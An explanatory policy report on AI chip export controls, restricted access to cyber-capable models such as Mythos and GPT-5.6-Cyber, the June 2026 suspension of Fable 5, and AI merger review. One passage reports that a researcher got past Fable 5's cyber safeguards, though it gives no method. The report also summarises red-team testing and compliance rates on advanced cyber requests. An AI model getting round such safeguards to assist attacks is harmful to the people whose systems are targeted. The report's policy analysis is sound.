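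In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Sellers there were asking up to about $489,000 for a rack of eight B200s, roughly 50% more than the American price. For a Chinese company that can find a smuggler, the export controls therefore work like a price increase of roughly 50%. ByteDance could afford that more easily than a start-up could, although a large company with business abroad has more to lose if American officials catch it buying smuggled chips.

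The best-known recent case involves unproven allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

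On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Listing a company is an administrative decision that doesn't require the government to prove a crime in court. There are also espionage allegations about a former Megaspeed executive, which the Chinese government calls unfounded.

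### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could rent chips in another country, which was easier than smuggling them. The 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not specify whether renting out computing power counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, well out of proportion to their economies, according to the National Law Review. Companies built data centres there and sold the computing power to Chinese customers.

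The rule of November 2026 is meant to end this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another country in the bottom group. The limit is equivalent to about 757 H100s, which would cost about $20 million to rent for a year at $3 an hour each. It covers all linked data centres together, so a Chinese developer can't divide a large training run among several of them. The developer might still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected companies. That would work for running models, because separate copies can serve separate users, but it would be a poor way to train a large model.

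Suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre won't provide the information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew about any violation. A data centre that bought its chips legally still needs a licence if it begins to serve Chinese customers above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

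The rule exempts data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. It also doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. The rule may not survive a legal challenge, because the bureau used to advise companies that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. The bureau also supported a bill to give itself authority over remote access, but WilmerHale points out that Congress never passed it.

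### Have the controls slowed China?

The best evidence that export rules have limited China's access to AI chips is the country's small and shrinking share of the world's AI compute. Lack of money doesn't explain it, given how much ByteDance alone planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2026. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem and that the bans on chips were. The 50% premium in 2025 is further evidence, because few companies would pay it if Chinese chips were just as good.

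Critics argue that the controls created the competitors they were meant to hold back. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, compares them with a law he voted for in 1998 that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts, which they could sell free of those rules. He says Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

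That is fast growth, but even if each chip equalled an H100, 572,000 of them would be less than 4% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The comparison with satellites is also imperfect, because European companies already knew how to build satellites and could get the parts elsewhere. Chinese chipmakers can't get the most advanced chip-printing machines, since only ASML sells them and it isn't allowed to sell them to China. It is hard to know how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused, because the Chinese government was subsidising a domestic chip industry years before 2022.

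The controls have had a much smaller effect on models than on chips, since the best Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones. Smuggled chips, rented chips and more efficient methods explain some of this. Chinese developers also have fewer chips left for serving customers, which a comparison of their best models wouldn't show. The controls have probably reduced China's compute substantially and set its best models back a few months, but they haven't stopped well-funded Chinese companies from building strong models.

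### Who gets the chips that China can't buy

The chip export rules aren't designed to limit private concentration in the United States, and they may increase it. No study appears to have measured this effect, so the argument is based on how the rules work.

Suppose Nvidia has 100 chips to sell. The large American cloud companies would buy 60, smaller American buyers 20, and Chinese companies 20. If the government blocks the Chinese sales and the other buyers divide those chips in proportion to what they would have bought anyway, the large companies end up with 75 and the small ones with 25. The small buyers get more chips, and the ratio between the two groups is still 3 to 1, but the large companies' share of all the chips has risen from 60% to 75%. If the large companies instead outbid the small ones for all 20 extra chips, they end up with 80 and the ratio rises to 4 to 1.

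Which of these is closer to the truth depends on who has cash and early orders, and both favour the largest companies. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, which suggests they expected to benefit from priority access to chips. But extra supply at home should also lower prices or waiting times for smaller buyers. The controls also reduce the income of Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the chain. It still earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China and the surrounding region in the three months to October 2026.

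American cloud companies have a clearer advantage abroad. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with headquarters in the United States as long as suppliers report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence to build a data centre that Microsoft could build in Malaysia without one. The exemption has a security reason, because officials can investigate and punish an American company more easily. But some customers will move from local providers to American ones, and the largest American providers are the most likely to have data centres nearby.

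To spread chips more widely, a government could reserve part of the supply for universities, clinics and small firms. The January rule protects orders from "customers in the United States" without distinguishing among them, so a Microsoft order for 100,000 chips has the same priority as a university's order for 100.

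## Limits on who may use a model

The developer of a hosted model has far more control over who uses it than a chipmaker has over who uses a chip. In April 2026 Anthropic used that control to keep its best model off the market and give it to a few dozen organisations. Two months later the US government began to influence who could use such models.

### Glasswing and Daybreak

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners. Ten are large companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia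 and Palo Alto Networks. The other is the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement.

Anthropic offered the participants a total of up to $100 million in free credits. After that they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, 2.5 times what OpenAI later charged for GPT-6 Astra. If 50 participants had shared the full amount equally, each would have had $2 million, enough for 48 billion tokens at a ratio of five input tokens to one output token. Companies that Anthropic had not approved could not buy access to the model.

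In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that, for most of these partners, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few small companies meet that criterion, although it measures reach rather than wealth. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, also received access. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools. If the number were 200,000, the programme's roughly 200 members would be 0.1% of them.

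OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, uses security companies as intermediaries. *Daybreak* (2026) names 28 initial partners, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were also in Glasswing. Most are large, such as IBM, Accenture and three of the Big Four accounting firms, but a few, such as SpecterOps, are smaller specialists. The partners could build into their products a version of GPT-5.5 for approved defenders, but their customers couldn't use the model directly. A hospital could therefore benefit from the model by hiring one of the 28, while a security start-up outside the programme had to compete with them using a more restricted model.

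OpenAI wrote that defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", and it supported open-source projects as well as selling to large firms. More than 30 projects joined a scheme that gave them expert help, ChatGPT Pro subscriptions and credits. Open-source projects often depend on a few people. In one study that OpenAI cites, 94% of widely used projects relied on fewer than ten developers for over 90% of the code added in a year.

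### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use with safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber requests. Vetted partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter that put both models under export controls.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, and faced penalties if it did not comply. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

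A researcher at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. The information led the government to act. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, one of its main suppliers of computing power and a Glasswing partner, and it also develops its own AI models. These commercial interests don't make the information wrong.

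Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and switched off both models for every customer that night. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that the reported weakness was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, and nobody had found a way to defeat them across a wide range of requests. The company conceded that someone would probably find one eventually. It supported letting the government block unsafe models, but only under a law with clear and fair procedures.

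The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic had no quick way to check the citizenship of all its users. An online service usually knows a customer's payment details and approximate location, neither of which proves citizenship. A French engineer in Boston and an American engineer in Paris would both have been easy to misclassify. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes the result of the letter as "tantamount to a blanket ban".

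Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Gartner, a research company, said this was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and public bodies in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Large customers could afford contracts with several developers, but a small firm that had built its product around Fable 5 had to find a replacement that weekend.

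### From exemption to withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5, which had more safeguards, stayed offline for everyone for a few more days. This makes sense if officials trusted the organisations more than the safeguards. It also meant that access returned first to users who had already passed a selection process.

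The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The department acted after Anthropic agreed to add further guardrails against misuse of Fable 5's cyber capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. The government therefore appears to have got some changes in return, but without the technical evidence, outsiders can't tell whether they removed a serious danger or gave both sides a way to end the dispute.

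The shutdown of Fable 5 lasted 19 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts international work on AI safety. A hospital or ministry that depends on a model has to plan for possibly losing access on a Friday evening, even if access returns within a month.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of early users

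OpenAI had planned to put GPT-5.6 on general sale on 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemption, but instead announced a preview for a small group of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI as saying that the government asked for the limit and that OpenAI told officials who was taking part. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed that month.

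OpenAI's statement leaves open whether officials could remove names from the list of partners or only saw it. PYMNTS reports that the White House approved the partners, a handful of American organisations. OpenAI customers who were not on the list had to wait about two weeks, whether they had a large budget or $20.

CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use new frontier models first. One of them said that future rollouts would need explicit government approval for each partner. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a programme to work with private companies on finding and repairing software flaws, and one source said it would also decide who got access to new models.

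A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The denial and the report can both be accurate in a narrow sense. No law requires OpenAI to ask permission, but it had publicly changed a launch at officials' request. Executive Order 14409 also lets agencies help choose trusted partners when a developer volunteers for review. The claim that officials would approve every future partner comes from anonymous sources, and later events support only part of it.

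### Access since the summer

OpenAI opened Daybreak to approved individuals as well as organisations on 10 August. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes some safeguards from OpenAI's general models so that they can be used for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cyber security, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can help with authorised tests that involve breaking into systems.

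OpenAI measured how often each version would carry out advanced cyber requests.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For these requests, extra spending on ordinary access could not achieve what approval did. The test measures a model's willingness to help more than its skill. On a separate test of turning a browser flaw into a working attack, ordinary Sol with Daybreak Blue access beat the specialised model under the standard step limit.

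OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber days after delaying Astra because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability and said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber functions, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Two days later the company began a wider rollout of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Paying customers could therefore use Astra for mathematics, programming and office work, but could not buy access to its full cyber functions.

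On 6 October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with three tiers of access for security professionals, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

- Defense Access is for work such as investigating attacks and checking flaws. Individuals on any paid plan can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that test defences by simulating attacks. They can have up to 75 approved users, and the target for a decision is two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower.
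- Specialized Access is for authorised tests of systems such as power grids and aircraft software, with up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target date.

Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier. Other organisations that run critical infrastructure qualify only if they show that they are authorised to test such systems and that the middle tier blocks work they need to do.

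These arrangements partly support CNBC's July report. The government has an acknowledged role in the highest tier, but Anthropic describes no such role for the other two, and a two-day decision on an individual's application would leave little time for government involvement. CNBC's sources doubted the future of the company programmes, but these have grown.

Mythos 5.2 also costs 68% less than Mythos Preview, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It is cheaper than Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Approval therefore matters a great deal for some cyber and biology work but very little for most other tasks.

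### Did approval replace price?

The table shows what money, nationality and approval each counted for under the successive arrangements.

| Model and period | What money could buy | Nationality | Who approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | Nothing without approval | No single nationality required; the partners added in June came from over 15 countries | Anthropic |
| Fable 5, 9 to 12 June | As much use as a customer could afford | No citizenship test | Nobody |
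| Fable 5 under the 12 June letter, as written | The same, but only for Americans | Foreign persons needed a licence | Commerce Department, for foreign persons |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 26 June, in practice | Nothing | Customers of every nationality lost access | Nobody could gain approval |
| Mythos 5, 26 to 30 June | Nothing without approval | American organisations, including foreign staff | Anthropic and the Commerce Department |
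| GPT-5.6 preview, from 26 June | Nothing without approval | American organisations, according to PYMNTS | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Fable 5 from 1 July, and GPT-5.6 after its broad launch | As much use as a customer could afford | No citizenship test | Nobody |
| Mythos 5.2, since November | Nothing without approval | None stated | Anthropic, with the government for the highest tier |

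The June shutdown did not make access more equal in a useful sense. A customer who had been spending $2 million a month on Fable 5 and one who had been spending $20 both lost access, and the 100,000 to 1 ratio between them returned when the model did. During the shutdown the letter still allowed Anthropic's American employees to use the models, so for two weeks the company that built them may have been almost the only one able to use them.

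Selective access had mixed effects. A model that costs the same as Mythos Preview could be sold openly or offered through a programme that admits a bank and an open-source project. The project has no budget but gets $2,000 in credits.

| Customer | Tokens under open sale | Tokens under approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approved bank with $2 million | 48 billion | 48 billion |
| Trading fund with $2 million, not approved | 48 billion | 0 |
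| Small security firm with $2,000, not approved | 48 million | 0 |
| Approved open-source project | 0 | 48 million |

Wealth no longer guarantees access, since the fund gets none. The project gets access it could not have bought. But the small firm is worse off. Under open sale it could buy a thousandth of what the bank could, and now it can't buy any. Total use falls by about half.

Which of these effects was larger in 2026 depends on who was admitted. The great majority of the named partners were large organisations, so in their first months Glasswing and Daybreak did replace price with an approval process that favoured incumbents. They also gave those incumbents a head start. OpenAI's offer to individuals came in August, four months after Glasswing launched, and individuals could not apply to use a Mythos model until six months after the launch. During that time, a small security firm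 could apply for fewer restrictions on some of Anthropic's weaker models.

The developers had a good reason to start with large companies, because their software runs on so many other people's computers. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a school with no AI budget becomes safer too. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The benefits of the work therefore spread much more widely than access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the partners the model for security work, so membership didn't entitle JPMorganChase to use it for trading. The partners still learned to use the model before their competitors did, and security companies could turn that experience into products.

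The October tiers favour large organisations less. An independent researcher needs a paid plan, identity documents and an account with the required security settings. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for the middle tier if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can document its work. It must also meet security conditions such as background checks and company-controlled devices. A two-person firm would have to set up what a large bank probably already has, so part of the barrier to access is now paperwork rather than the price of tokens.

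Approved firms can sell the results of their work, but Anthropic requires separate permission for each service and doesn't let the firms' customers prompt the model. These restrictions make leaks less likely. They also keep the approved firms as middlemen, so customers who could have used the model directly have to pay the firms' margin.

Critics of the government's secret review framework warn that Washington may be deciding who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Early users can adapt their products to a new model before rivals see it. The two-week GPT-5.6 preview was too short for this to matter much, but a preview of several months would give early users a considerable advantage.

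Unlike price, approval also carries the risk that officials will refuse a company for reasons unrelated to security. Before Mythos Preview appeared, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred its contractors from using the company's technology. Anthropic sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that the government could use a role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. No one has shown that officials chose any of the 2026 partners for political reasons.

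### Is using a model an export?

The June letter relied on a broad reading of export law. Under the Commerce Department's rules, exporting includes sending goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States can also count as an export, which is why the letter covered foreign residents and employees.

Someone who uses a hosted model normally receives none of these things. The user sends a request and gets text back, while the weights stay in the data centre. The department had advised since 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not in itself an export of the software or hardware involved. Even the Diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have controlled closed weights, put no new limit on customers who used a hosted model.

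The government can make two arguments in reply. The first is that a model's answer might itself contain controlled technology, such as working code for an attack. That could justify limiting some answers, but it is a weak basis for stopping a foreigner from using Fable 5 to translate a letter. The second, broader argument is that a person who can use a model at will has gained its capability, even without receiving the weights. This describes the security risk well, but a court would still have to find that Congress gave the department power over services as well as goods and technology.

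The department's later conduct makes its position harder to defend. In June it treated the use of a model as an export even if every chip involved was in the United States, but its November 2026 rule on renting chips does not cover chips inside the country. The failed bill on remote access also suggests that many people thought the existing law did not go far enough.

A company would have difficulty raising these objections in court because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary court review of federal agencies. A developer could still claim that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but a lawsuit could take months while its model was off the market. Anthropic obeyed, and the dispute ended in under three weeks without a ruling on these objections. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export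 precedent* identifies this use of export controls as the new development in the case, more than the reported weakness.

Companies have had to prepare for another suspension. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Anthropic now checks identity documents for its cyber programme. Extending these checks to all users would make it easier for officials to cut off foreigners, because American customers would keep their access and so would not complain.

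### The case for limits and the complaints of allies

Officials had a serious reason to want a delay. A model that finds flaws quickly helps whoever uses it first, and repairs take time. One official told Axios that Anthropic's model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic had originally restricted Mythos Preview for much the same reason. It expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months and wanted defenders to use that time.

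This is a stronger argument for giving people who maintain important software a short head start than for a rule based on nationality. As written, the letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a Japanese hospital. The government could answer that foreign intelligence services are the most capable attackers and that American police can arrest people at home. But a foreign service could work through an American company or a stolen account. Vetting users for particular work, as both developers now do, targets the danger more precisely.

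Foreign users had reason to complain about both the decision and the way it was made. British officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but British customers still lost the model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to American models as a privilege that Washington can withdraw within days, even from allies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics. Countries with their own cyber agencies can try to negotiate, and by late June OpenAI had agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. A small company in a country without an agreement has nobody to negotiate for it.

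Some of the president's allies also objected. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the order showed that officials no longer considered the American AI export programme relevant. David Sacks, who had also advised the White House on AI, warned that limits on access would depart from Trump's strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The strategic concern doesn't depend on the interests of Sacks, a longtime technology investor, or of AI developers, who lose sales when a launch is late. A foreign customer who can't rely on an American model has a reason to keep an open-weight Chinese one as a back-up.

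Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue on Lawfare that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI at all. They prefer better domestic regulation, which they think is possible without stifling competition. Kimi K3's cyber results only partly support their argument, because the model was still well behind the closed models on the hardest tasks. Limiting access can therefore give defenders more time in the most dangerous areas, though probably months rather than years.

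### If China limits its own models

The value of open-weight models as a back-up depends partly on the Chinese government, which already has some of the powers it would need to restrict Chinese models. In 2020 it began requiring companies to get a licence to export several AI technologies, including those behind personalised recommendations. This gave it a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm. Since 2023 many companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The 2023 rules mainly cover services inside China, so they do little to control what foreigners can do with a model after its developer publishes the weights.

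China has the same security reason as the United States to set limits. Anyone who downloads a Chinese model can use it to attack Chinese networks, which is why Ethan Mollick doubts that Beijing would want models as capable as Mythos to be open. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise conclude that relying on open-weight models is politically riskier than people usually assume. But publishing weights has helped Chinese developers win foreign users who might not trust a service hosted in China, and the developers would lose some of that business under a ban.

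Beijing could choose a milder limit, such as delaying publication until Chinese companies had repaired their systems, or letting developers sell hosted access while keeping the weights private. Under the second option, foreigners could still use the model, but independent hosts could no longer compete to offer it cheaply, and the Chinese government could cut off users as Washington did in June. A rich bank could still use American models. A small firm that had moved to an open model because it couldn't afford a closed one would have to keep using an older version or pay more.

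## Competition law, public provision and taxes

A rule about who may use a model doesn't change who owns the model or the chips it runs on, but governments can also act directly on ownership and supply. They can stop one company from buying another, make a developer serve its rivals, fund computing power for people who can't afford it, or take a share of the profits.

### Why many AI deals escape merger review

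Competition authorities try to review mergers in advance, because separating two companies after they have combined their staff and systems is slow and often fails. In the United States, companies must report most purchases worth more than about $134 million to the authorities, then wait, usually 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate further. The law forbids a purchase that may substantially reduce competition, but the government needs a court order to block it.

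When two merging companies sell the same thing, officials start with the concentration index described earlier. If the buyer has a% of the market and the other company has b%, the merger replaces a² + b² with (a + b)², so the index rises by 2ab. A company with 20% that buys one with 5% adds 2 × 20 × 5 = 200 points. Under guidelines from 2023, the US authorities presume a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800.

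The formula gives zero when the two companies are at different stages of the supply chain. Officials then have to show that the merged company could use one business to harm competitors of the other. This is harder to prove, but the threat of a trial can be enough to stop a merger. In December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a British company whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals license. Nvidia gave up the $40 billion deal two months later, and Arm still licenses its designs to those rivals. The case is good evidence that merger review can limit concentrated ownership in the chip industry.

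However, many of the most important AI deals have not been purchases of whole companies. An investor can take a minority stake, which leaves the developer formally independent. US rules exempt a passive stake of up to 10% of a company's voting shares from notification, whatever it costs. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and decided in March 2025 that it could not review it as a merger, because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, which dated from 2019, had not turned into control.

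A company can also license a start-up's technology and hire most of its staff without buying any shares. Microsoft did this with Inflection in 2024. The CMA treated that deal as a merger but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. Nvidia made a much larger deal of this kind with Groq, a chip start-up, in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* reports that the deal was worth $20 billion and included hiring Groq's chief executive.

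The US Justice Department has since examined the Groq deal. Investigators have looked into whether Nvidia unfairly offered more of its AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* If it did, a customer who could afford the chips might still have had to buy other products to get them.

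In January 2025 FTC staff published a report on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It drew on information the FTC had ordered the companies to provide. The investors had received rights to a share of revenue or profit, and some consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change providers, leave rivals short of computing power and engineers, and give investors confidential information about their competitors' models. The report did not impose any remedies.

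There were many more partnerships like these three. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that the CMA counted over 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. By December 2025 the CMA had taken no formal action on them. A law could require companies to report any deal above a certain size that transfers most of a start-up's staff or gives an investor rights over its decisions. But minority investments paid for Anthropic's growth into a serious competitor to OpenAI, so a general ban on them could leave fewer developers at the frontier.

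### Hugging Face and Cursor

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The Indian Express's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that the platform hosts more than three million open-weight models and that 18 million developers use it. Many of these developers rely on free downloads because they can't afford to build models, so the sale could affect poorer developers as well as Nvidia's competitors.

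Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. Critics replied that Nvidia could still make the models on the site run fastest on its own chips. Outsiders would easily notice if Nvidia excluded a rival's chip altogether, but it would be much harder for them to prove that Nvidia's engineers had put less work into supporting it. The danger is limited because anyone can copy open weights to another site, so Nvidia would control a convenient site for developers but not the models themselves.

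Stan (2026) wrote on 28 October in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* adds that the questions are part of a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden and may lead to no action. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

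SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, went through much faster. The companies announced a partnership in April 2026 that let SpaceX either buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. In June, SpaceX chose to buy, and it completed the deal on 14 August. No competition authority appears to have tried to stop it.

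AI Central's *Access Revoked* reports that SpaceX paid for the $60 billion business entirely in its own shares, diluting existing shareholders by only about 3%. A company with a very high market value can therefore buy a business at that price without spending cash. SpaceX already owned the Grok models, the Colossus data centres and the social network X, and now also owns a tool that many programmers use to reach other developers' models. The 2ab formula would capture little of this, because most of these businesses sell different things.

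### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

Meta bought Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, for about $2 billion in December 2025. Chinese engineers had founded the company in China and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. Beijing began an investigation in January, and in March it barred two of the founders from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the companies to cancel the completed deal. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cites a person briefed on the agency's thinking, who said that reversing a completed deal was hard in practice. The person described the order as more of a warning about similar deals and a bargaining chip before a summit with Trump.

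The companies reversed the sale anyway. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by 12 June. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that in August Manus told some users it would delete the data they had created since the sale. By comparison, the FTC sued Meta in 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025. An American court could not have pressured the parties by banning the founders from travelling.

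The order reduced what one very rich company owned, but it had little to do with competition. It prohibited foreign investment in Manus, so it would not stop an equally rich Chinese company from buying the start-up. Accounts differ on how much of Manus was still in China. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports that its development teams were in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale, while Liu (2026), in *China blocks Meta's acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*, writes that it had moved most of its operations to Singapore. If Liu is right, Beijing is claiming authority over companies that have largely left China.

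China has since extended its control over such deals. IBTimes UK cites a report that American investors now need government approval to put money into large Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance. Since 1 December, Chinese investors have had to report new investments made through companies they control abroad at least ten working days in advance, whatever the amount. The requirement previously applied only above $300 million, according to Singh's *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology outflows*.

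Companies already have to register before control of a listed Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A draft list of export controls from October also covers the weights of models that were trained on sensitive data and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best. Kimi K3 meets the size threshold. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government has promised automatic licences or other simple procedures for open-source technology. For now, Beijing therefore seems more concerned about foreign ownership and private transfers than about free publication.

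These rules may also make ownership inside China more concentrated. A start-up that can't sell to Meta or raise money from American funds will probably turn to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which have already invested in several developers. Founders can avoid this by starting their companies abroad, and Liu reports that analysts expect some to do so.

### A duty to supply on equal terms

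A company can lose access to an AI model after one of the developer's competitors buys the company. American competition law does little to prevent this, because it generally lets companies choose whom to deal with. Courts have only rarely required a dominant company to supply a rival. According to Economic Policy's summary, *AI monopolies*, Korinek and Vipra recommend non-discrimination rules once AI becomes an essential service like electricity, so that a private monopolist can't decide arbitrarily who gets the technology.

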